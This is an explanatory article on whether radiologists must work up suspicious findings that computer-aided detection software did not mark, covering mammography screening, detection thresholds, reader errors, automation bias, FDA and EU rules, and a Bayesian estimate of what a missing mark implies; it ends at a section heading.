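# Should radiologists be required to work up suspicious findings that computer-aided detection did not mark?

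## How radiologists read images with detection software

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks places on a medical image that may be abnormal and leaves a radiologist to judge what they are. Clinics use it on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), on chest X-rays and CT scans, and in CT colonography, where it marks possible polyps in the bowel. Because the software leaves some cancers unmarked, device labels have long included instructions to read the whole case before looking at the marks and not to drop a suspicion just because no mark appeared. Whether radiologists should be required to follow these instructions depends on how screening works, how the software places marks, and how people miss cancers. Most of the evidence comes from mammography.

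### From mammogram to diagnosis

Screening mammograms are for women who have no symptoms. A technologist takes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. Many machines also produce tomosynthesis images, a stack of thin slices through the breast in which normal tissue is less likely to hide an abnormality. A radiologist, who may be off site, reads the images later alongside any earlier mammograms.

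In this reading, the radiologist decides only whether anything deserves a closer look, not whether it is cancer. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Screening and Diagnostic Mammography* strongly discourages a final assessment at this stage, even for an alarming finding. The radiologist instead assigns category 0 ("incomplete") on BI-RADS, the standard American reporting scale, and recalls the woman. The work-up begins with extra views, often with the breast compressed or magnified at the suspicious spot, and frequently an ultrasound. If the finding still looks suspicious, the radiologist recommends a biopsy, which a pathologist examines to determine whether it is cancer.

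Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, counted recalls, biopsy recommendations and cancers in 458,175 American tomosynthesis screens from 2011 to 2018. Radiologists recalled 38,203 of them, or 8.3%. After further imaging, they recommended a biopsy in 7,546, about one in five of the recalled cases. Cancer was found in 2,638 of the recalled cases. A cancer diagnosis followed within twelve months of 380 negative screens, a rate of 0.8 missed cancers per 1,000 screens.

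England recalls far fewer women. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports 68,664 referrals for further checks and 16,677 cancers in 2023/24, or about one cancer for every four referrals. *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers the following year, or 9.0 per 1,000 women. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* describes a programme with an even lower recall rate, in which two radiologists read each case.

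| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 screens | Recall rate | Recalls that prove to be cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, tomosynthesis, 2011–2018 (Onega and colleagues) | 5.8 | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| US, 2D digital mammography, 2011–2018 (Onega and colleagues) | 5.3 | 10.3% | 5.2% |
| England, 2023/24 (NHS England; rates by arithmetic) | about 8.6 | about 3.5% | about 24% |
| Low-recall double reading (*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*) | 6.4 | 2.3% | 27% |

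The rows can't be used to rank performance directly, because the screening differs. England invites women from 50 to 71 every three years, so more cancers have time to grow between screens, while the American figures include many women in their forties and many shorter gaps. But much of the difference in recall depends on how much suspicion a radiologist thinks is enough to justify one. This threshold also varies between individual radiologists. Experts have proposed 5% to 12% as an acceptable recall rate, but in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, which cover 2011 to 2021, only 71.5% of 165 American radiologists reading tomosynthesis fell inside that range. A duty to work up every finding the radiologist considers suspicious would therefore mean many more recalls for some radiologists than for others.

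### How the software places its marks

*Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), guidance from the US device regulator, the FDA, for makers of chest and colon software, lists the parts of a typical CADe program. Mammography programs work in much the same way. The program first filters out noise, outlines the organ and brings the brightness to a common scale. It then picks out candidate regions, such as a cluster of bright specks that might be calcifications or a dense patch that might be a mass. For each candidate, it computes features, which are numbers that describe properties such as contrast, shape and edge sharpness. A classifier, which the manufacturer has trained on images with known diagnoses, combines the features into a score. The program marks each candidate that scores above a threshold.

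If a region scores below the threshold, the program does not mark it. The radiologist cannot tell whether an unmarked region scored just below the threshold, scored close to zero, or was never picked out as a candidate.

Why not set the threshold low enough to catch everything? Because the scores of cancers and of normal tissue overlap. A faint mass in dense tissue can score lower than thousands of harmless shadows, and a threshold low enough to include the mass would include the shadows as well. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, had radiologists re-read about 10,000 British screening cases with a program called ImageChecker. They set it to mark about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, at a cost of 1.5 and 1.0 false marks per case. Over 1,000 screens that comes to some 2,500 false marks,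 against perhaps nine cancers. A lower threshold would have caught some of the remaining masses and buried them among still more false marks, and radiologists read worse when there are too many of those. Every usable operating point therefore leaves some cancers unmarked. (A few cancers are beyond any threshold, because they do not show on the image at all.)

ImageChecker belonged to the generation of programs, sold from 1998 to about 2015, whose engineers chose the features by hand. In a deep-learning system, a neural network learns which patterns to use from large numbers of labelled images. These systems generally produce fewer false marks for the same number of detected cancers, but a missing mark is harder to explain because there is no short list of features to inspect. They still use a threshold, and setting it still involves a trade-off between detecting more cancers and producing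 fewer false marks.

Computer-aided detection software (CADe) only marks suspicious regions, while computer-aided diagnosis software (CADx) estimates how likely a finding is to be disease, or of what type. In practice the distinction is not always clear. The ImageChecker version that Gilbert and colleagues used drew a bigger mark when the score was higher, and many deep-learning products both mark a region and grade it. The distinction still matters here because a low CADx score is an explicit assessment of a particular finding, and the absence of a CADe mark is not.

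Triage software sorts whole examinations. It may move urgent cases up the queue, or set aside cases it classes as normal so that no radiologist reads them. The review article *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a simulation in which triage cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80 minutes to 36, though the longest waits could grow. A patient whose examination the software fails to flag may therefore wait longer, but a radiologist who later reads it has no marks to rely on.

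Radiologists use CADe in two ways. In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the whole case unaided before switching on the marks. In Gilbert and colleagues' study, readers wrote down any abnormalities, opened the marks, went back to the marked areas, and then recorded any new findings and their recall decision. In concurrent use, the marks are on the screen from the start, which removes a step and means the radiologist never forms an opinion of the case without them.

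### How radiologists miss cancers

Beginning with chest X-rays, the radiologist Harold Kundel and his colleagues tracked readers' eyes to find out what happens when they miss something. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, set out the resulting classification:

- In a search error the eyes never land on the abnormality.
- In a recognition error they land on it briefly and move on.
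- In a decision error they stay on it or return to it, and the reader still does not report it.

According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% of missed lung nodules were search errors, in which the radiologist never looked at the nodule. The rest were classified by how long the radiologist looked at the nodule. About 25% were recognition errors, with less than 600 milliseconds of looking, and 45% were decision errors, with more.

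Those percentages deserve some caution. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* argues that any single time cut-off must misclassify some errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. The mix of errors also depends on the image. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the traditional view as a roughly equal split in bone, breast and lung. In tomosynthesis, according to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, missed calcifications divided evenly between search and recognition errors, while missed masses were mostly recognition errors. Reviews of errors in ordinary practice, without eye tracking, give a similar but less detailed picture. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60% to 80% of errors to not seeing the abnormality and the rest to misjudging it. So most misses are probably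 failures to notice, but a large minority happen after the radiologist has noticed something.

Radiologists have difficulty catching their own search errors. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and were then no better at pointing out where they had looked than at guessing where somebody else would have looked. An instruction to read the whole case cannot reasonably mean looking directly at every part of it, because experts look at less of an image than novices do. In one chest CT study, readers searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules.

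### What a mark can repair, and what its absence can do

A mark can correct a search error by drawing the radiologist's eye to a place it had skipped, or a recognition error by making the radiologist look again and for longer. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, saw both effects in a small experiment with three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays. Each radiologist read the X-rays with boxes marking suspected nodules, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly surrounded a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer than they did without the box, and all three found more of these nodules.

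Decision errors are more stubborn. The radiologist has already looked at the spot and judged it harmless, and a mark there adds only that the program scored it above a threshold, as it does with thousands of harmless spots. Gilbert and colleagues even trained their readers to dismiss marks, with practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%. In the main study 119 cancer cases had a mark in the right place, and the readers let 22 of them go. (Some of those mammograms dated from years before the diagnosis, when the signs were slight.)

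A missing mark can make all three kinds of error more likely. Radiologists who expect the software to find abnormalities may search less of the image. They may glance at an unmarked area and move on without a second look. And when they are undecided about something they have seen, they may decide against recall because the software did not mark it.

In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, twelve X-rays showed a nodule but had no box anywhere. One radiologist got eight of the twelve right in the session without boxes and only two in the session with them. The other two each did slightly better in the session with boxes. Three readers and twelve images are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers drew the boxes themselves to imitate a detection program. But the result suggests that some readers rely heavily on the marks and others hardly at all.

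Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for looking or checking less carefully because a machine is also checking. A mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, summarised by Matsumoto and colleagues, may be an example. With software support, readers looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the breast overall. Their accuracy went up, so the narrower search did no harm on balance, but it would harm a woman whose cancer was unmarked and in the part that a reader left out. In Matsumoto and colleagues' own experiment, however, readers covered more of the lungs when a correct box was on the screen.

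Automation bias is following a machine's output, or the absence of one, despite contrary evidence that the person has or could have had. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports a controlled mammography study in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the software was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. When the software wrongly suggested downgrading a finding that a reader had correctly judged suspicious, experts accepted the suggestion as readily as trainees did. The software displayed explicit suggestions, which put more pressure on readers than a missing CADe mark does, so the effect of a missing mark may not be the same size.

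The instruction to read the images before turning on the marks is aimed at complacency, in which the radiologist never gathers the evidence. It does nothing about automation bias once the marks are on, because that bias can affect how the radiologist judges evidence already gathered. Suppose a radiologist has read a mammogram properly and found something that would ordinarily justify a recall. Such a finding has roughly a 7% chance of being cancer in the United States and roughly 24% in England. The radiologist then turns on the marks and sees that the software has not marked the finding. What should the radiologist be required to do next?

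## What the two rules say and whom they bind

In the ImageChecker manual, *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), Hologic, the program's maker, warns that the software does not mark all lesions and that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because a mark is missing. Under this unmarked-finding rule, a radiologist who has found something worth a recall should recall the woman even if the software did not mark it. The same list of warnings includes the read-first rule, which says that radiologists should turn on the marks only after the first reading.

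Both are instructions from a company to its customers. How much they demand, and whether anybody has to obey them, takes some working out.

### The labels from 1998 to 2023

The read-first rule dates from the FDA's approval of the first ImageChecker on 26 June 1998. In its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the FDA describes the device's purpose as bringing regions of a mammogram to the radiologist's attention "after the initial reading has been completed", to reduce "observational oversights". These are roughly the search and recognition errors described in the eye-tracking studies. Three days later, the FDA (1998) told the public that the computer highlights suspicious areas after the radiologist has done the initial evaluation.

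Later mammography programs adopted the rule. The firm Innolitics republishes the FDA's files on many of them. *KODAK MAMMOGRAPHY CAD ENGINE* contains a November 2004 approval with almost the same sentence. The 2012 and 2013 approvals in *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* and *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0* shorten it to review "after completing an initial read".

The most detailed version is in the FDA's 2002 summary for the Second Look program, which Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK (TM)* reproduces. Mammograms were still on film, and the program printed its marks on a sheet called a Mammagraph. The radiologist was to read the films as usual and decide whether the woman needed a work-up before looking at the sheet. The radiologist then looked again at the films wherever the sheet had a mark. If it had none, no second look was necessary. The summary adds that "work-up decisions must not be based on the Mammagraph"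 but on the mammogram and the clinical information.

A radiologist who follows this procedure exactly keeps every work-up she chose before seeing the sheet and may add more after seeing the marks. In the company's trial, ten radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms and recommended a work-up for 657 of the women. After looking at the printouts, they recommended 20 more, for a total of 677.

The procedure matters because the program missed cancers. In a separate test on 930 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, Second Look put a mark in the right place on 791. A radiologist who let the printout decide would have dropped some of the other 139. The FDA concluded that the potential for missed lesions was no greater than without the software, and attached a condition: "when Second Look is used as labeled". (There is an unstated condition too: a first reading free of automation complacency,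 which a label can't secure.)

The rule has also spread to chest X-rays. In August 2023 the FDA (2023) cleared VisiRad XR, a machine-learning program that marks possible nodules and masses, as an aid "only after the physician has performed an initial interpretation". The marks appear on a copy of the X-ray that opens behind the original. If the program finds nothing to mark, the copy carries the words "No Nodules/Masses Found". The program's sensitivity was 83% in the maker's own test, so this message can appear on an X-ray that does show a nodule. Such an explicit message might lead a physician to dismiss a finding, but the indications for use, the official statement of the product's purpose, have no counterpart to ImageChecker's sentence about unmarked findings.

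### A weak rule and a strong one

ImageChecker's sentence can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, radiologists must not become less suspicious of a finding because the software did not mark it. On the strong reading, they must fully work up every finding they consider suspicious.

Suppose a radiologist notices a small, smooth density and leans towards recall. She turns on the software's marks and finds none there. She then checks a mammogram from three years earlier, finds the density unchanged, and decides against recall. She has broken the strong rule, because she suspected something and did not work it up. She has kept the weak rule, because the old mammogram changed her mind, not the missing mark. If she had skipped the old mammogram and dismissed the density because the software had not marked it, she would have broken both rules.

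The labels support the weak rule. A radiologist can be dissuaded only from a work-up she was already inclined to do, so Hologic's sentence applies when she has her own reasons for one. It rules out dropping the work-up because the software did not mark the finding, but she can still drop it for a good reason. Second Look's instruction is broader because it keeps the printout out of work-up decisions altogether, so a mark is not a reason to recall a patient either. Like Hologic's sentence, it does not require a work-up for every suspicious finding.

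The sentence in ImageChecker's manual is, if anything, slightly weaker than the weak rule, because it covers only what the radiologist does, not what she believes. If a missing mark lowers her estimate of the chance of cancer from 30% to 20% and she recalls the woman anyway, she has followed the manual. This difference disappears for findings close to her threshold for recall, where any loss of suspicion would change her decision. Many findings are probably that close, since few American recalls turn out to be cancer.

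Neither version requires radiologists to recall patients for everything they notice. Mammograms show many things that radiologists correctly ignore, such as lymph nodes and calcium in ageing arteries. Even the strong rule applies only to findings the radiologist considers suspicious, and none of the labels specifies how suspicious a finding must be, so radiologists with very different recall rates can all follow the instructions fully.

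The weak rule is awkward because it concerns a radiologist's unstated reason for a decision. A report of "no recall" looks the same whether the radiologist based it on an old mammogram or on a missing mark.

### What the FDA requires, and of whom

The FDA does not require radiologists to do these things. Its requirements bind other parties and, for the unmarked-finding rule, also differ in content.

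The FDA sorts devices into three classes and regulates class III most strictly. Mammography CADe started in class III, where each product needed its own approval. The agency moved the software to class II on 21 February 2020, according to the FDA record for ImageChecker. The FDA said it wanted to streamline review and get the software to patients sooner, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. To sell a class II product, the maker normally files a "510(k)" notification showing that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. The maker must also meet the "special controls" for that type of device.

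For mammography software, those controls are in regulation 21 CFR 892.2070, which also covers software for breast ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay. As Innolitics reproduces them, they are binding and require the label to describe the intended reading protocol in detail, describe training that addresses the protocol, and discuss situations in which the device may fail. The maker must also have test results showing that readers did better with the device when they used it according to its instructions.

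All of these requirements bind the manufacturer. The regulation requires a label to contain a reading order but does not specify which one. It also does not require a statement about unmarked findings. A manufacturer might meet the requirement to discuss failures by warning about dense breasts or poor image quality, without saying what to do when a mark is missing.

The 2022 guidance from the FDA, which the agency first issued in 2012, is a separate document with less force. It is advice to manufacturers on preparing a 510(k), and a notice at the front explains that "should" means recommended and not required. It applies to software for colon CT, lung CT and chest X-rays that falls under another regulation, 21 CFR 892.2050. Mammography software is outside it. So is VisiRad XR, which reads chest X-rays but went through under 892.2070. (Companion guidance from the FDA on clinical testing does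 cover mammography. It too is non-binding.)

The guidance includes a model warning, which manufacturers can copy, that users should not rely solely on the software's output but "should perform a full systematic review and interpretation of the entire patient dataset". This warning is weaker than the read-first rule, though often mistaken for it, because it calls for a complete reading without specifying when. A radiologist who goes through every image with the marks on from the start has complied. The FDA also recommends that training cases include typical false negatives, which would at least show new users the kind of lesion the program misses.

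The FDA mostly cannot regulate how radiologists use these products, because Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects practitioners' freedom to use a legally marketed device on a patient as they judge best. A radiologist who opens the marks early on a read-first product is using it off-label, which breaks no FDA rule. But a company would generally need a new clearance to sell the same product for concurrent use.

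Mammography is a partial exception, because under the Mammography Quality Standards Act the FDA makes rules for clinics and the doctors who read for them. According to the American College of Radiology, these rules cover the readers' qualifications, a 30-day limit for sending out reports, and the auditing of results, among other things. The FDA might therefore be able to require American radiologists to read mammograms first, if Congress or the agency wanted that, but the requirements the College lists don't include such a rule.

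### Where the read-first rule has gone

For some newer mammography products, the FDA has accepted the opposite order, with the marks on from the start. The label in iCAD's *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software Labeling and User Manual* describes tomosynthesis software for radiologists to use "concurrently". iCAD also now holds the approval for Second Look. Having the marks on from the start is attractive mainly because it might save time.

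MammoScreen followed the same pattern. Innolitics lists both the first version, which handled 2D mammograms, and version 2.0, which added tomosynthesis, as a "concurrent reading aid". MammoScreen marks findings and scores the suspicion for each finding, each breast and the whole examination. Products that combine detection with grading in this way fall under yet another regulation, 21 CFR 892.2090, and the FDA is still clearing them. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists a clearance for one, Saige-Dx, dated 15 June 2026.

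The warnings have changed along with the reading order.

| Software | When the radiologist sees the marks | Limit on using the output |
|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker 9.1 (Hologic) | After the first reading | A missing mark should not dissuade the user from a work-up |
| Second Look (Innolitics) | After deciding whether a work-up is needed | Work-up decisions must not rest on the printout |
| VisiRad XR (FDA) | After an initial interpretation | Not for making or confirming a diagnosis |
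| MammoScreen, first version (Innolitics) | From the start | Management decisions should not rest solely on the analysis |

Second Look's label kept the printout out of the decision altogether. Because MammoScreen's label uses the word "solely", a radiologist may treat a low score or a missing mark as one reason among several for dismissing a finding, but not as the only one. MammoScreen's label openly drops the read-first rule. It also drops the unmarked-finding rule, or keeps it only for a radiologist who has no other reason to dismiss the finding, and this change is much easier to overlook. Innolitics has the same warning, including the word "solely", for the later MammoScreen 4.

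The change has some merit. Hologic had good reasons for telling users to discount a missing mark. ImageChecker did not look for thickened skin, a retracted nipple or changes since an earlier mammogram, and it was less sensitive to masses wider than 2.5 cm. If a radiologist was worried because a density had grown, a missing mark was no reason to worry less, because the program had not compared the mammograms. MammoScreen 4 can use earlier mammograms, so its failure to flag something may be more informative than ImageChecker's was, though neither warning gives the figures needed to tell how much more.

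The reading order on a label also reflects how the maker tested the product. In VisiRad XR's study, 24 readers read each X-ray unaided and then immediately looked at it again with the marks. Their sensitivity rose by 7.6 percentage points and their specificity fell by 8.6. Those results are evidence about second-reader use, which is what the label allows. An FDA advisory panel recommended that makers of mammography software test both orders, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD*. So a read-first instruction is good evidence that the maker tested that order, but not that anyone found the other order dangerous. In the United States the instruction now varies by product, so a radiologist who reads at two clinics could have to follow opposite instructions.

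### Professional bodies and European law

The profession has mostly not filled this gap. The American College of Radiology's mammography parameter, revised in 2023, covers CADe and double reading together in two sentences. It states that both "may be used" and that both may slightly increase sensitivity, usually with more recalls or biopsies. It sets no reading order and gives no instruction about unmarked findings. The College adds that its parameters are educational and do not set a legal standard of care, but courts have sometimes considered them in malpractice cases.

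A newer document, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, deals with AI directly. The American College of Radiology wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, and the College's council approved it in May 2026. The College called it the first of its kind (American College of Radiology, 2026). It covers CADe along with triage, diagnostic and generative tools. It centers on the "qualified end-user", a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI and judge whether the AI's output is valid.

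That requirement concerns ability, so a radiologist who could read a mammogram unaided but never does, because the marks are always on, still qualifies. It helps with unmarked findings because only someone who can read alone will suspect a finding that the software did not mark. The parameter also recommends that users know the manufacturer's instructions, and it suggests that practices may track how often radiologists override the software. But it allows practices to depart from those instructions. For example, a practice should not use triage software for diagnosis unless it "has made an informed decision to use it 'off-label'". Like the mammography parameter, it states that it is not a legal standard.

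European law will put more weight on the instructions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes most diagnostic imaging software, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act names), and disregard or override its output. This protects a radiologist's power to recall a woman for an unmarked finding but does not create a duty to do so. Article 26 is stricter. It requires the organisation using the system, here the hospital or clinic, to take measures to ensure that its use follows the instructions. A read-first instruction in a European manual would therefore bind the hospital, which it does not do in the United States. A concurrent-use instruction would be just as binding, and the Act does not specify which of the two a manual should give.

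None of these duties apply to medical devices yet. They were due to apply in August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the new date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### The petition to skip premarket review

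If the two rules are set out in the label, it matters who checks the label. In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some manufacturers from 510(k) review. The exemption would have covered detection, diagnosis and triage software, including mammography CADe (Federal Register, 2025). For detection software, a company would have qualified if it had one earlier clearance for a detection or diagnosis product and its own plan for training users and monitoring the product after sale. The special controls would have stayed in force, so labels would still have had to describe a reading protocol, but the FDA would no longer have examined the protocol, or the study behind it, before the product went on sale.

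The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption request on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed the exemption, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) was among the opponents. The agency did not accept that one clearance shows a company can be trusted with its next product. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies had earlier authorisations. The agency also held that detection and diagnosis software need different kinds of test, so experience with one does not carry over to the other. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency would not accept manufacturers'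 own monitoring plans in place of review. Harrison.ai replied in *Closing the AI innovation gap* (2026) that it had never wanted fewer safeguards, only a quicker route to more comprehensive tools.

One of the FDA's reasons bears directly on unmarked findings. When it considers an exemption, the agency looks at whether users would readily notice a change that made the device less safe. The FDA disagreed with the petition's argument that radiologists would notice because they have the images in front of them. It pointed out that the correct diagnosis for an individual patient may not be known until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis, and that in screening mammography a doctor often can't tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy.

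The agency's example was a mark that is present, but a missing mark is even harder to check. A work-up exposes a false mark within weeks. But if the radiologist dismisses a real cancer because the software did not mark it, there is no work-up, and the mistake is discovered only when someone diagnoses the cancer later.

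## How much a missing mark should lower a suspicion

Software that marks most cancers and skips many harmless findings is more likely to skip a harmless finding than a cancer, so a missing mark gives a radiologist some reason to worry less. How much less is a short calculation from three numbers, but getting the right numbers is harder.

### The calculation

Suppose a radiologist finds something on a mammogram that she thinks has a 5% chance of being cancer. That is close to the average for American recalls, which was slightly higher than 5% in Onega and colleagues' data and 3.4% among general radiologists working without AI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

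She turns on the marks and there is none on her finding. What she should now think depends on two properties of the software. Its sensitivity, Se, is the chance that it marks a cancer of this kind. The other property, f, is the chance that it marks a harmless finding that looks equally suspicious. The software leaves a share 1 − Se of the cancers unmarked, and a share 1 − f of the harmless findings, so Bayes' rule gives:

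posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − Se) / (1 − f)

If Se and f are equal, the fraction is 1 and a missing mark should not change her suspicion. The further Se is above f, the more a missing mark should lower it.

The ImageChecker manual gives a value for Se. Hologic let each clinic choose among three operating points and tested all three on film mammograms of 767 cancers that appeared as masses, 588 that appeared as calcifications, and 445 normal cases.

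| Operating point | Masses marked | Calcifications marked | False marks per case | Normal cases with no mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 95% | 1.0 | 48.3% |
| 1 | 88% | 96% | 1.5 | 35.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 97% | 2.0 | 24.5% |

The manual doesn't give a value for f. The rate of false marks per case can't be used instead, because it includes marks on spots that no radiologist would find suspicious, while f covers only harmless findings that the radiologist did find suspicious. We will assume f is 0.4 for illustration.

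If 50 of 1,000 findings like hers are cancers, the other 950 are harmless. If the cancers are masses and the software is at its middle setting, it marks 44 of the cancers and 380 of the harmless findings. That leaves 576 unmarked findings, of which 6, or about 1%, are cancers. Working up 1,000 such unmarked findings would turn up about 10 cancers, compared with 50 if the 1,000 findings were chosen without regard to the marks.

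The answer depends heavily on Se. In *Computer-aided detection output on 172 subtle findings on normal mammograms*, Ikeda, Birdwell and colleagues (2004) ran a commercial program on mammograms that radiologists had read as negative but where cancer later appeared. The program marked 72 of the 172 spots where it appeared, or 42%. With Se at 0.42, the software marks only 21 of the 50 cancers, leaving 29 cancers among the 599 unmarked findings, or 4.8%. Working up 1,000 unmarked findings would therefore detect about 48 cancers, so a missing mark should barely lower the radiologist's suspicion.

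These results can be compared with the BI-RADS "probably benign" category, which is for findings with no more than a 2% chance of cancer. A woman with such a finding usually has follow-up imaging in six months instead of a biopsy. The category applies to findings that a radiologist has already worked up, so it is only a rough guide to who should be recalled. By that standard, 10 cancers per 1,000 is low enough to wait, but 48 is more than twice the limit. With a 5% prior and f at 0.4, the software has to mark at least 77% of cancers like the one suspected for a missing mark to bring the suspicion under 2%.

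The choice of f matters less. If f were 0.2, the two answers would be 0.8% and 3.7%, which are still on opposite sides of the ceiling.

### Sensitivity to what?

The two values of Se differ so much because they describe different cancers. Hologic's test set consisted of cancers that had been found and biopsied. Ikeda and colleagues looked for cancers that were hard to detect. They collected 493 pairs of mammograms in which radiologists had read the earlier one as negative and the later one, taken an average of 14.6 months afterward, showed a cancer. Five radiologists who did not know the outcome then read the earlier mammograms. The 172 spots are those that at most two of the five thought worth a recall.

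Neither figure quite fits a radiologist who already suspects a finding. The 42% is too low, because the unmarked-finding rule concerns only findings that a radiologist suspects, and none of the five readers recalled 82 of the 172. The program marked 48 of the other 90, or 53%. At that rate, a missing mark would lower a 5% suspicion to 3.9%. The program also marked a larger share of the spots that more readers recalled: 29% of those that nobody recalled, 49% of those that one reader recalled and 59% of those that two did.

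The 88%, however, is too high for subtle cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), one program marked 94% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening. On the earlier, "negative" mammograms of 31 women who developed cancer within two years, the same program marked only about half. It marked ten of the eleven cancers that reviewers thought had been plainly visible, but only five of the twenty where they saw minimal signs. Most of these women had only one view of each breast, which probably made the program look worse than it was, but that can't easily explain the gap between the two groups.

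So the headline sensitivity is most accurate for conspicuous cancers, which are the ones for which a radiologist needs it least. If she thinks an obvious mass has a 30% chance of being cancer, a missing mark at Se = 0.88 lowers that to about 8%, and she should still recall the woman. A missing mark could change the decision only for a borderline finding. Borderline findings tend to be subtle, and Se is lower for subtle cancers, so a missing mark should lower her suspicion less.

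### Which cancers go unmarked

Some of ImageChecker's omissions follow from its design. It generally counts specks of calcium as a cluster only if there are at least three, each at least 0.15 mm across and within 3 mm of another. It marks a pair only if the two stand out in contrast or shape. On any one image, it places at most two mass marks, plus at most two for masses that coincide with calcifications. A suspicious mass can therefore go unmarked because the program ranked other spots on the image higher, which is a weak reason to be less suspicious of it.

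ImageChecker does not compare mammograms, so when growth is a radiologist's only reason for worry, the program marks cancers about as rarely as harmless findings. Se and f in the formula are then nearly equal, and a missing mark should not change her suspicion. The same is true when her only reason is thickened skin or a retracted nipple.

The program is weak at detecting large masses, and can detect some of them only by comparing the two breasts. This weakness is unlikely to mislead many people, because a radiologist who has seen a large mass will not usually need the computer to mark it too.

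Architectural distortion is a more serious weakness. The breast tissue looks pulled or puckered, often with no visible lump. According to the review *Why we still miss breast cancers*, 12% to 45% of missed breast cancers look like this. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD* reports a 2006 evaluation in which Stamatia Destounis and her colleagues ran CADe on 202 biopsied lesions and counted the marks by type. The table below applies the formula to the sensitivities found by Destounis and colleagues and by Ikeda and colleagues, with the prior at 5% and f at 0.4 throughout.

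| Type of finding | Share marked (Se) | Cancers per 1,000 unmarked findings |
|---|---|---|
| Calcifications (Diagnostic Imaging) | 90% | 9 |
| Masses (Diagnostic Imaging) | 61% | 33 |
| Subtle findings that one or two of five readers recalled (Ikeda and colleagues) | 53% | 39 |
| Architectural distortion (Diagnostic Imaging) | 44% | 47 |

A radiologist using that generation of software could reasonably have been somewhat less suspicious of calcifications it did not mark, but she should have ignored a missing mark on distortion. She also needed to check both views before calling a finding unmarked, because in the same evaluation the software marked 65% of masses on only one view.

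Deep-learning systems still have weak spots, though different ones from older programs. In the largest recent count, Sung Eun Song and colleagues in Seoul ran a commercial program on the mammograms of 1,082 women with invasive cancer. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* reports that the program missed 14% of the cancers, more often small, low-grade ones and those in dense tissue. Radiologists judged 62% of the misses to be actionable, meaning that the image showed enough to justify doing something. AuntMinnie attributes the misses to dense tissue in 56 cases, a location outside the usual area of the breast in 22, architectural distortion in 12 and faint, shapeless calcifications in 5.

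In two studies, the cancers that the software missed tended to be small. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that the software had missed and at least one radiologist had caught with 11 that the radiologists had missed and the software had caught. The median size was 9 mm for the software's misses and 21 mm for the radiologists'. When 14 other radiologists looked at the software's misses, they put the chance of cancer at 26% on average, which is more than enough to justify a recall. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the software missed 8 of 95 cancers. Seven were masses, and they were also smaller than average.

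The results conflict on other features. Distortion was a major weakness in 2006, but Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) found it to be a strength of the Transpara program, which they tested in Germany in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The program caught 33 of 36 cancers that showed distortion, while the average radiologist caught 24. It did worse on triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, missing 4 of 12. In Seoul, however, the cancers missed most often were hormone-receptor-positive, a type that is more common and often slower-growing. The numbers are small and the programs may differ, but a radiologist who learned which cancers one program tends to miss could still be quite wrong about another program.

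### What became of unmarked findings in Sweden and Germany

The calculations so far have used an invented value for f. Two prospective studies provide enough data to calculate both Se and f for findings that radiologists actually recalled, and to count the cancers directly.

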